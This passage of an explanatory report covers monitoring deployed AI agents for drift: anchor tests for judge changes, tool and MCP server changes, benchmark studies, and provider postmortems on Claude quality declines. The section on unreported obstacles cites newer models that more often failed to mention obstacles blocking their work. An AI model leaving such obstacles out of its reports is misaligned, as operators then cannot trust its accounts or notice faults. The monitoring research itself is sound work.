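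New requests, a new model or a broken tool cannot affect the anchors, so apart from false alarms, only a change in the judge can set off the anchor test. Unlike the judge's own old scores, human scores also show whether the new judge is closer to people's opinions or further away. Li's main experiment uses ten bets, one for each direction on each of five scoring criteria. The anchor alarm goes off when any bet multiplies its starting wealth by 100, which caps the chance of a false alarm at 10%.

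A stricter judge lowers both the live and the anchor scores. If the live test raises an alarm first, the operator may wrongly blame the agent. Li therefore adds a guard window, a waiting period after an alarm on the live scores. If the anchor test also raises an alarm before the window closes, the monitor attributes the drop to the judge. A longer window reduces wrong attributions but delays the response to a real decline.

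Li tested the monitor on two sets of about 1,500 items that people had already scored, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. To imitate a silent update, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored the same items slightly higher on most criteria, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five live items, the monitor detected the swap in all 60 streams of replies and 50 of 60 streams of summaries, typically taking about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 live items, it detected the swap in only 4 of 60 streams from each set, which suggests that a small set of anchors, rescored infrequently, will rarely reveal a subtle change.

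The harder test kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores for the replies by 0.04 to 0.15. With a guard window of 50 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 streams. A window of 300 items cut this to 10. For the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the longer window cut the errors from 5 to none. Larger changes in the judge are easier to attribute because the anchors reveal them sooner.

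A cheap judge scores every item, and the expensive judge scores the anchors and a random 30% of the items. Together they cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. Li also found that the operator has to monitor each topic separately. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a decline in one topic that the cheap judge scored too generously.

If the judge and the agent change together, the monitor is designed to return the verdict "judge", so a real decline in the agent can go unnoticed until someone rescores the recent runs with a judge they trust. In the tests on replies, the monitor also missed about a third of real declines in the system. The judge changes were real, but Li assembled the streams from existing data, so the results don't show how often judges change in practice.

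Anchors also cover only old kinds of work. If the judge became stricter only about gift cards, it would score the April refunds as before, and the anchors would not reveal the change. An unchanged judge can also misjudge a new model's shorter replies, as shown earlier, and old anchors would not reveal that either. The shop should therefore add recent, human-scored runs to the set from time to time and keep the results for old and new anchors separate.

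### Failures that no monitor reports

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes cases in which a system is failing while every measurement stays in its normal range. The paper collects 36 public incidents and classes 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that an audit, a manual review or a complaint exposed the problem rather than an alert. The evidence does not support using this figure as the share of AI failures that monitoring misses.

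The incidents come from court documents, regulators, published reports and the press. Failures that a monitor catches early seldom appear in these sources, so the collection probably overstates the silent share. Five of the 19 silent cases are evaluation failures, which the paper defines as silent. Without that class, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second person agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all 20 incidents checked, but did not check whether the failures were silent.

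The paper has other errors. A severity column, supposedly for public incidents only, rates 71% of infrastructure failures as critical or high. Only four of these failures are public, so the share would have to be a multiple of 25%. The figure matches five out of seven, and there are seven failures if three composite incidents that Bajaj wrote are included. In a worked example, the paper's formula gives 5% where its table has 50%. One of the opening cases, the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, concerns accounting software from 1999, not an AI system.

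The paper draws a useful distinction between failures the operator could detect with data it already has and failures that no available signal would reveal. If the shop stores every refund in its database but never compares the records with the agent's messages, it can catch mismatches with a daily query. If the payment supplier never confirms whether the money arrived, no judge or dashboard can provide that information, and the shop has to get it from the supplier or from its customers.

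## Experiments and field records on changing tools

Some tool changes are much easier to notice than others, and no single monitor catches them all. If the shop's payment supplier has never confirmed whether refunds arrive, the shop knows it lacks that information. It is a bigger problem if a supplier that used to send reliable confirmations starts confirming payments that failed, because the shop's monitors will still treat its confirmations as correct.

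### Six kinds of tool change

The table lists six kinds of change, roughly from the most visible to the least:

| Change | What the agent receives | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is gone | An "unknown tool" error, or a list without the tool | Comparing published tool lists |
| The tool is failing | Timeouts or server errors | Error rates by tool and type |
| The tool has a new name | An error for calls to the old name | Comparing published tool lists |
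| The arguments are different | An error if the old call no longer fits, otherwise nothing unusual | Comparing schemas, error rates |
| The description is different | No error, but the model may use the tool differently | Comparing descriptions, then rerunning fixed tasks |
| The interface is the same but the effect is different | A normal-looking result | Test calls with known answers, checks on effects |

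*AgentCheck* (2026), a test bench for agents that use MCP, also groups tool faults by how visible they are to the agent. Its execution faults include timeouts and changed fields, and its data faults include outdated values, contradictions and empty results. An agent should treat an empty result as missing information rather than as a "no".

A schema is the machine-readable part of a tool's definition. It gives each argument's name and type and whether it is required. A program can detect changes by fetching the tool list at regular intervals and comparing every name, description and schema with a saved copy. This check needs no model and can reveal a new name before any customer's request fails.

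The comparison also reacts to harmless edits. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) therefore tests monitors for false alarms as well as misses. Its benchmark has 174 artificial changes that break something a stored skill (a set of instructions the agent reuses) relies on. It also has pairs of identical versions, and pairs in which the text or values changed but the skill still works. By this standard, a monitor should alert the refund agent's operator when the order number is renamed, but not when an unused tool gains an optional argument.

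Renaming a tool can do indirect damage if the records of its past use are lost. *TabAgent* (2026) uses a small classifier to shortlist tools, based partly on such records. When the tools' names changed to a different style of capitalisation, its precision stayed at 0.79 if the records carried over but fell to 0.55 if they were lost. A monitor that treats a renamed tool as a new one would similarly lose the tool's error history. Training can also make models more dependent on exact names. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), this dependence grew as models learned from worked examples, while reinforcement learning kept accuracy steadier.

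Error rates are most useful when the operator calculates them separately for each tool. Suppose a gift-card lookup receives 2% of the refund agent's tool calls, and every tool normally fails on 1% of its calls. If the lookup stops working altogether, the overall error rate rises only from 1% to about 3%, but the lookup's error rate rises to 100%. The type of error helps the operator find the cause, since timeouts suggest an overloaded service and unknown-argument errors suggest a changed schema.

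*MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) recommends logging the tool's name, a hash of the input (a short code that identifies it), the response time, the output size and any error code for every tool call. Output size can reveal that a search tool has started returning empty lists, which produces no errors. The operator should also count how often the agent uses each tool, because no error appears when the model stops choosing one.

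### Why a valid call can change its meaning

A schema limits what an agent may send to a tool, but the tool's code determines what the call does. Suppose the shop's refund tool has an optional argument for the payment method. The agent leaves it out because an omitted method has always meant the customer's original card. If the developers change the default to store credit, the agent's call is still valid and the tool still returns "refund complete", but the customer gets no money back. A change of units, account settings or underlying data can also alter the effect of a valid call without causing an error. The tool's description may also become false if nobody revises it when the code changes.

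Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found real releases of MCP servers that handle the same call differently. A call that creates a code repository without specifying its visibility makes the repository public in version 1.3 of GitHub's server and private in version 1.4. Similarly, when a call to Microsoft's Azure server omits the network setting, the older of two successive releases leaves public network access open and the newer one closes it.

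The published definitions of these tools changed along with the defaults, so comparing the old and new definitions would reveal the difference. In two other cases, the tools' behaviour changed but the relevant definitions did not, so comparing definitions could not reveal the change. An older release of a widely used Git server treated a certain argument as a command option and created a file, while a newer one rejected it. One release of DBHub, a database tool, accepted a call that changed the database even in read-only mode, and a later release refused the same call. Both updates were security fixes that operators would want.

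A server can also change after a model writes a call but before the tool runs it. Kim and Kang tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool. The model wrote its call under one definition, and while the call waited for permission, the server switched to a version with a different default. All 12 waiting calls had the new version's effect. Human approval lengthens this wait, and the approver would be reviewing a call whose effect was about to change.

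A gradual update creates a related problem. Kim and Kang ran two old and two new copies of the GitHub server behind one address, so each call could reach either version. A call written for the new version requested a public repository whenever it reached an old copy. Specifying "private" in the call prevented this. The refund agent should therefore always state the payment method and any other argument whose default matters.

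Their more complete remedy links each call to the tool version the model saw, and allows a newer version only if its effects stay within what the operator approved. They tested it on six pending calls, three of which would have made a repository public under the available version. The method completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Approving the whole release completed all six calls and made three repositories public, while requiring the exact original version blocked all six.

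### Test calls and checks on effects

In a test call, a program sends a tool a fixed input and compares the result with the known answer. The shop could create a dummy order and look it up every hour without going through the agent. Neither the model nor customers' requests can affect the result, so a lasting difference points to the tool or the connection to it. The choice of inputs determines which changes the test can catch.

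Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how much the choice of test inputs affects whether problems are found after an update. They used 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, which many tools run on. Some of the changes are silent. For example, Python's function for adding numbers now returns slightly more accurate totals, which may no longer match those stored in a ledger. When the researchers ran old programs unchanged on the new versions, typical inputs revealed a problem in only 34 of 52 test tasks. Adding one input aimed at the documented change revealed it in all 52, but the researchers wrote these inputs and required them to reveal the problem. In a fairer test, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote up to three inputs per task after being given the release notes, but not the programs or the hidden tests. Its inputs revealed the problem in 50 of the 52 tasks.

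The main question was whether such tests catch wrong repairs to the old programs. Checks on typical inputs let through 41% of all the wrong repairs possible in the setup, and adding one input written from the release note cut this to 6.5%. Both checks blocked only 1% of correct repairs. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing among prepared fragments, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna wrote just 23 wrong programs that ran cleanly, so its figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a stronger model's rare mistakes can be harder to catch.

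The study did not include web services, and its best inputs came from release notes, which don't exist for an unannounced change. An operator can instead base test calls on how the agent uses the tool. For the refund agent, these should cover calls that omit the usual arguments, orders with no items left to refund, and payments split across several cards.

Test calls are less suitable for tools that take actions, because the shop can't refund real customers every hour just to test the tool. It can use a test account instead, or check the agent's real calls by comparing each requested refund with the payment supplier's ledger. The check should use a source other than the tool, since a faulty refund tool may also return a faulty confirmation.

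*Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents as their tools change across several versions. A run succeeds if the agent makes all the changes to the environment that the task requires, even if it also makes others. Checks on deployed agents should also look for changes nobody requested, such as a second refund for the same purchase.

### How often public tools change

Early benchmarks called real web services. These services often changed or shut down, which made scores unstable, according to StableToolBench, a 2024 benchmark that *MCPEvol-Bench* cites. *MCPEvol-Bench* also includes a two-part field study of the newer MCP servers.

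In the monitoring part, the researchers tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12, when the other 48% were unavailable. (The paper's introduction gives the unavailable share as 20.7%, but that is the fall in percentage points.) If an agent had started with five working servers of this kind that failed independently, the chance that all five still worked in week 12 would have been at most about 19%.

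More than a quarter of the Smithery servers already failed in the first week, which suggests that nobody was maintaining many of them. Servers that businesses pay for are probably more reliable than these. The paper attributes the decline mainly to "bad request" and internal server errors caused by incompatible updates. But a weekly test records only the error, and a "bad request" can also mean that the tester's request was out of date.

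The researchers also examined 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. Between a server's first version and its latest, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. The time between those versions differs from server to server, so these figures don't give a monthly rate. They also describe published packages. An operator who runs a fixed version gets the changes only when upgrading, while the user of a remote server gets them whenever its owner decides.

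The most common changes in both parts were new tool descriptions, added tools, new argument descriptions and added optional arguments. Old calls normally stay valid after such changes, so an operator who monitors only error rates would miss them.

### The MCPEvol-Bench experiment

To test whether such changes harm agents, the researchers took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had the model DeepSeek-Chat write tasks for them, of which they kept 201. On average, the agent could choose from about 26 tools and needed about four calls to finish a task. Claude Opus 4.5 then edited the servers' code over five rounds. In each round it picked one of 11 kinds of edit based on the field study, such as adding a tool or rewording a description. The edits had to keep the original functions working, and automatic tests checked the result.

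Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers, after three rounds of edits and after five. DeepSeek-Chat scored how well they fulfilled each task on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
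| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The percentages are changes in a judge's score, not in the share of tasks completed, so GPT-5.4's fall of 13.7% is about one point out of ten. Each score is an average of five evaluations. If the variances in the paper's appendix measure how much those five evaluations differed, GPT-5.4's fall is about five standard errors, but Claude Opus 4.6's is slightly less than two and could be due to chance.

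The difference between Sonnet and Opus is a clear case of interaction between model and tools. Switching from Opus to Sonnet with the original tools raises the score by 0.07, and five rounds of tool edits lower Opus's score by 0.38. If an operator made both changes and their effects simply added, the score would be 6.84, but Sonnet scored 6.18 with the edited tools. The interaction therefore lowers the score by another 0.66 points, a larger effect than either change has on its own. An operator who tested Sonnet only with the original tools would have missed this drop.

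Neither calls with invalid names or arguments nor choices of the wrong tool increased much. Most of the additional errors were in planning (such as skipping a necessary step) and reasoning (such as misreading a result), which each rose by about a third. The paper's introduction gives the rises as 34.1% for planning and 35.6% for reasoning, but its results section swaps the two figures. A monitor that counts rejected calls would have missed most of the additional errors.

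In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted a station's name or code, and the agent searched for all trains between the two cities. After an edit, the tool's description also mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up one code for each city and found only the trains between those two stations. Every call worked, but the score fell from 10 to 5.

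*MCPEvol-Bench* estimates the effect of each kind of edit in score points:

| Kind of edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adding a tool | −0.96 |
| Adding a tool and revising related descriptions | −0.90 |
| Rewording a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Removing a tool | −0.13 |
| Removing arguments | +0.08 |
| Replacing a tool | +0.10 |

These estimates are rough because, when a server had undergone several edits, the researchers divided the change in score evenly among them. If a task's score fell two points after a server added a tool and shortened an argument list, they attributed one point to each edit, even if the new tool had caused the whole loss. A kind of edit that often accompanies harmful ones will therefore look harmful too. Using Shapley shares instead would require scores for the different combinations of edits.

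Another reason that removing a tool had little effect is that the editing model had to move the tool's essential functions into another tool, so agents could still do the work. *TabAgent* found that its shortlists improved when it removed tools that the task didn't need and got worse when it removed those it needed. Operators should still treat it as urgent when a tool that the agent uses disappears.

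### Why the check on real versions runs backwards

The design favours the original servers. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks using the original tools as input, and the researchers kept only tasks rated at least 9 out of 10 for solvability with those tools. Almost any change to the tools could lower scores on these tasks, even if the new tools were equally good. A fairer design would also include tasks written for the edited servers and run both sets of tasks on both versions of the servers.

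It is also uncertain how closely a model's edits resemble those of human developers. The researchers compared code changes by the similarity of their embeddings. On one general-purpose measure, the model's edits scored 0.63 against real updates, compared with 0.71 for real updates against each other and 0.42 for random pairs. This is decent evidence that the edits look realistic, but not that they affect agents in the same way as real updates do. The edits also had to preserve existing functions, so the experiment left out the outright breakage that was so common on Smithery.

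The researchers therefore repeated the test with 50 real older versions and 86 of the tasks:

| Model | Current version | Historical version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.56 | 6.63 | −12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.33 | 6.47 | −11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.40 | 7.10 | −4.1% |

*MCPEvol-Bench* takes these differences as confirmation that real changes cause the same trouble. However, real updates go from the historical version to the current one, and scores rise in that direction, by 14% for GPT-5.4. The simplest explanation is that agents do best with the version for which DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks, whether the other version is older or newer. Developers may also have improved their servers. Either way, the check does not show that real updates make agents perform worse.

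A mismatch between tasks and tools can still cause problems. The shop wrote its agent's instructions for April's tools, and they may fit July's less well. But customers don't write their requests with a particular tool version in mind, so the benchmark probably overstates the harm to a live agent. The finding that models differ in how well they cope is more convincing than the size of the losses, because Opus lost the least of the three leading models in both tests.

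The paper also tests whether adding reflection, planning or memory modules reduces the losses. These modules raised GPT-5.4's score on the most heavily edited servers from 6.24 to between 6.52 and 6.71. The paper gives no scores for them on the original servers, so they may improve performance generally without helping the agent handle change.

### False descriptions and newer models

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, includes models newer than any in *MCPEvol-Bench*. The researchers altered one part of a task at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps, or the tool definitions. Each change removed something useful, added something irrelevant or inserted an error, but the researchers made sure that the agent could still complete the task. Ten models, all using the same harness, attempted 25 office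 tasks and 25 tasks in software applications.

Every model scored lower with the alterations, but the size of the drop varied widely. On the office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6, Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 88.0 to 47.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score before the alterations, so an operator who chose a model on that basis would have picked one of the most fragile. These averages cover all four parts of the task, not just the tools. Each starting score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's fall of 4.9 points amounts to little more than one task.

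The paper breaks down the tool edits by type for one model, Hunyuan-3-High:

| Edit to the tool definitions | Cases | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a description to make it false | 19 | 21.1 |
| Changing the list of permitted values | 6 | 16.7 |
| Adding a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 |
| Removing a tool | 19 | 5.3 |

In one case, a file reader was falsely described as able to open only certain types of file. The tool still worked, so the agent got no error that would correct its belief. In successful runs, false descriptions also increased token use by nearly 98,000 tokens on average, more than any other kind of edit.

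These percentages correspond to a net loss of only four tasks for false descriptions and one task for each of the other edits, and chance could easily produce such differences. *MCPEvol-Bench* makes the result on descriptions more credible, since it also found that changes to the text harmed agents without breaking any calls.

The two studies disagree about added tools, which were the most harmful edit in *MCPEvol-Bench* and the least harmful in Xu and colleagues' study. This may be because Xu and colleagues added tools that were irrelevant to the task, while those in *MCPEvol-Bench* extended the same server and may have competed with tools the agent needed. *MCPEvol-Bench* also divided blame evenly, which may have exaggerated the effect of added tools. The evidence is too weak to assume that a new tool is harmful or harmless, so it is sensible to rerun the fixed test set when one appears.

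Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it into the answer. The sample covers only failed runs from one fragile model, and some of them might have failed without the alteration, because an agent doesn't always succeed twice on the same task.

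### Wrong values without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the baseline that this audit lacks. Six models, a pair each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, worked on 24 tasks with simulated tools. In most of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan introduced one fault partway through: a timeout, a missing tool, an error that rejected an argument as if it had been renamed, or a believable but wrong result. Wrong results included numbers that were off by 20% to 60% and lists with an item missing. A judge model then used the agent's next message to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

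| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Believable wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

Agents objected to about a quarter of correct results. If they would have objected to the same share of wrong results regardless of their values, the wrong values themselves prompted an objection in only about 44% of the remaining cases.

An agent's objections are therefore a poor way to detect wrong values. If 1% of a tool's results are wrong and agents object at the rates in the table, they will object to wrong results in 0.59% of all cases and to correct results in 26.5%, so only about one objection in 46 will concern a wrong result. A change in the objection rate could still be informative, but someone would have to check the values to find out what it meant.

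Kraishan also measured whether agents recovered, by comparing the environment's final state with that of a fault-free run. Even two fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. A missing tool lowered the figure to 39.9%, but the other faults left it between 59% and 61%, which is within ordinary variation. This measure can make wrong values look harmless. If the refund agent reads the wrong delivery date and gives it to the customer, the error doesn't affect the database, so the run counts as a recovery.

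The faults in this experiment were also easier to overcome than lasting drift would be. Each occurred once, and later calls worked normally. For example, after an error saying that an argument had been renamed, the agent could retry with the old name and succeed. If the argument had really been renamed, the old call would fail every time.

*SSCBench* (2026) points out that the results of such experiments depend on whether a later tool call reveals the true value before the agent acts, only afterwards, or not at all. In Kraishan's experiment, a second lookup could return the correct number and expose the first as wrong. A tool that has drifted will return the same wrong number each time, so repeating the lookup won't expose the error. Agents may therefore notice lasting changes even less often than these figures suggest.

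Neither an extra reasoning phase nor an instruction to check every tool result helped. Models with the reasoning phase noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than models in the same family without one. They changed their plans more often but did not recover more often. The instruction made no measurable difference in the one pair of Claude models that Kraishan tested it on. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that a short warning helped when models only had to judge a single result. Checking may be harder in the middle of a task with many steps.

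These models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which may well detect more. But the advice to monitor what tools return, as well as their errors, doesn't depend on the exact percentages. The shop can have a program check that a refund never exceeds the order's value or that a delivery date isn't before the order date. These checks apply to every result and stay the same when the shop changes models.

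### Obstacles that agents don't report

If an agent notices a fault but doesn't mention it, Kraishan's measure counts the fault as unnoticed. An operator who reads only the agent's messages also can't tell whether it noticed. OpenAI (November 2026) reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two of its tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

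This kind of change can hide a rise in tool faults from a monitor that relies on the agent's reports. Suppose tool faults block 10% of the refund agent's runs, and the old model reports the problem in 80% of those blocked runs, so 8% of all runs end with a reported problem. The shop then switches to a new model that reports the problem in only half of blocked runs, and in the same month a warehouse update raises the share of blocked runs to 16%. Reported problems stay at 8% of all runs, so the dashboard doesn't show the increase in faults.

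According to OpenAI, instructions added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kraishan's result, because reporting a known obstacle is probably easier than recognising a wrong value that looks normal. The shop could add a similar instruction to its harness, but it should still count blocked runs from tool errors in the traces and missing refunds in the database. It can then compare that count with the number of obstacles the agent reports. If the gap widens after a model update, the agent's reports have become less complete, even if the tools work as well as before.

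## Incident reports from providers and users

An operator who tests an agent from outside can usually learn that something changed, and sometimes when, but rarely why. Incident reports can help explain the cause because their writers can inspect the servers, the harness or months of logs. Providers usually publish their reports, called postmortems, after customers have complained for weeks, so the reports also describe which of the provider's own checks failed.

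### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse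 answers to short requests.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many in a row. Misrouted requests would have clustered in the same way in an operator's tests.

Suppose, more favourably, that each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted and that a probe could recognise every misrouted reply. The operator would need about 375 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one such reply, by the formula given earlier for partial substitution. A fall in the success rate would have been far harder to detect. Even if every misrouted request failed, an agent's success rate would have dropped only from 80% to 79.4%, and detecting that takes about 62,000 different tasks in each period.

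The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers (TPUs are Google's AI chips). It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when the company undid the change.

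The third fault took longest to understand. Before choosing Claude's next token, the server discards very unlikely ones, keeping the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches, say, 99%. The model runs across many chips, which must all use the same ranking. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped, and had added a workaround. This happened because the chips did some of the arithmetic with 16 bits and some with 32, so two steps could rank different tokens first.

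In late August 2025, engineers fixed the arithmetic and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. If the model gives 97% probability to the bracket that closes a tool call and the server loses that token, the server has to choose among the tokens that share the other 3%, and the call won't parse.

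The bug appeared or disappeared depending on factors unrelated to the prompt, including whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change there on September 4. It withdrew the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too.

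Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations, having engineers do spot checks, and releasing changes to a small "canary" group first. It concludes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and when complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Examples from users helped Anthropic separate the faults. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

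Customers learned about the faults in stages. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice that described a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality, ending on August 28. A Sonnet 4 operator relying on that notice would have had no reason to suspect the provider on August 31, the worst day of the routing error. The operator could have learned more by running the same tasks through another cloud company. Amazon's service misrouted at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Google's misrouted less than 0.0004%.

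### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Faults in the harness caused the next wave of complaints. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic used a dialog to tell users about the change and made the setting easier to find in later versions, but most people kept the default. It restored high effort as the default on April 7 after users said they preferred it.

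On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Anthropic caches recent prompts, which makes the next request cheaper, but drops them after a period without activity. Claude Code was therefore supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude then had no record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also changed the prompt each time, so the cached version could not be reused, which probably caused the complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

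On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal tests had found no decline. In the prompt ablation mentioned earlier, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

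A small test set could easily have missed this drop, since with 200 tasks instead of 780, the paired comparison described earlier has only about a 30% chance of detecting a 3-point fall. The drop could also be a false alarm, because engineers ran several evaluations. Anthropic gives no error bar for the 3%, but the same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The three changes affected different people at different times. A user with default settings and short sessions would have noticed a decline on March 4 and a recovery on April 7. A user who chose high effort but left sessions open over lunch would have had no trouble until March 26. A company that called the model through its own harness should have noticed nothing, since Anthropic found no fault in the API. Together, the complaints looked like one broad decline from early March to late April, though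 none of the three changes was active between April 11 and 15.

Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. One involved server message queuing and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers testing the public version did not see it. The bug had already passed code reviews and automated tests, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code and the related code, and the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

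InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds two complaints that the postmortem doesn't cover. Users said that Claude Code handed subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. One user reported that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. An operator can check for both problems by recording the full system prompt and the model's name for every call, including subagents' calls.

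### What 6,852 session files could show

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo had filed a detailed complaint on GitHub. Laurenzo directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD and, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The analysis behind the complaint covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published the full text, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from the logs:

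| | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures come directly from the traces and need no judge, so other operators could easily copy them. The analysis was also right that Claude had begun to reason less. It estimated that the median block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in a Hacker News thread, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, that two changes would have affected this. One was the lower default effort, and the other, made on February 9, let the model decide how long to reason.

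The dates make the February change a more likely cause of the drop in reasoning than the lower default of March 4. Estimated reasoning had already fallen to about 560 characters in the first five days of March and was about 600 after March 12, so the lower default made little visible difference. Anthropic's postmortem does not list the February change among its three causes. InfoQ finds that the symptoms in the analysis align closely with those three, but the logs end on April 1, so they cover only a week of the deletion bug and none of the period when the length limit was in place.

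The analysis attributed the complaints to a different change. In early March, Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning, and the hidden share rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 100% a week later, just as the complaints increased. Cherny answered that this affected only the display. Users could not confirm this from the logs, which no longer contained the reasoning, so the analysis estimated its length from a coded signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks that still had both the reasoning and the signature, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The estimate works only if that relation stayed the same once the text was hidden, which users could not check.

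The work had also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The first period is also a small baseline, with about 1,160 edits (inferred from 72 edits to unread files making up 6.2% of the total), compared with nearly 15,000 between March 8 and 23. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, before any of the changes Anthropic has described. This large drop suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the kind of work.

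Two of the more dramatic figures are unreliable. A script that blocked Claude from stopping early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user added the phrases it looks for in response to particular incidents and says the script was unnecessary in the good period, so the earlier zero may only mean that nobody was counting early stops. The second figure is a reported 80-fold rise in requests to the model, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, on about the same number of user prompts. The February request count must be incomplete, because there were 5,608 prompts that month and each needs at least one request.

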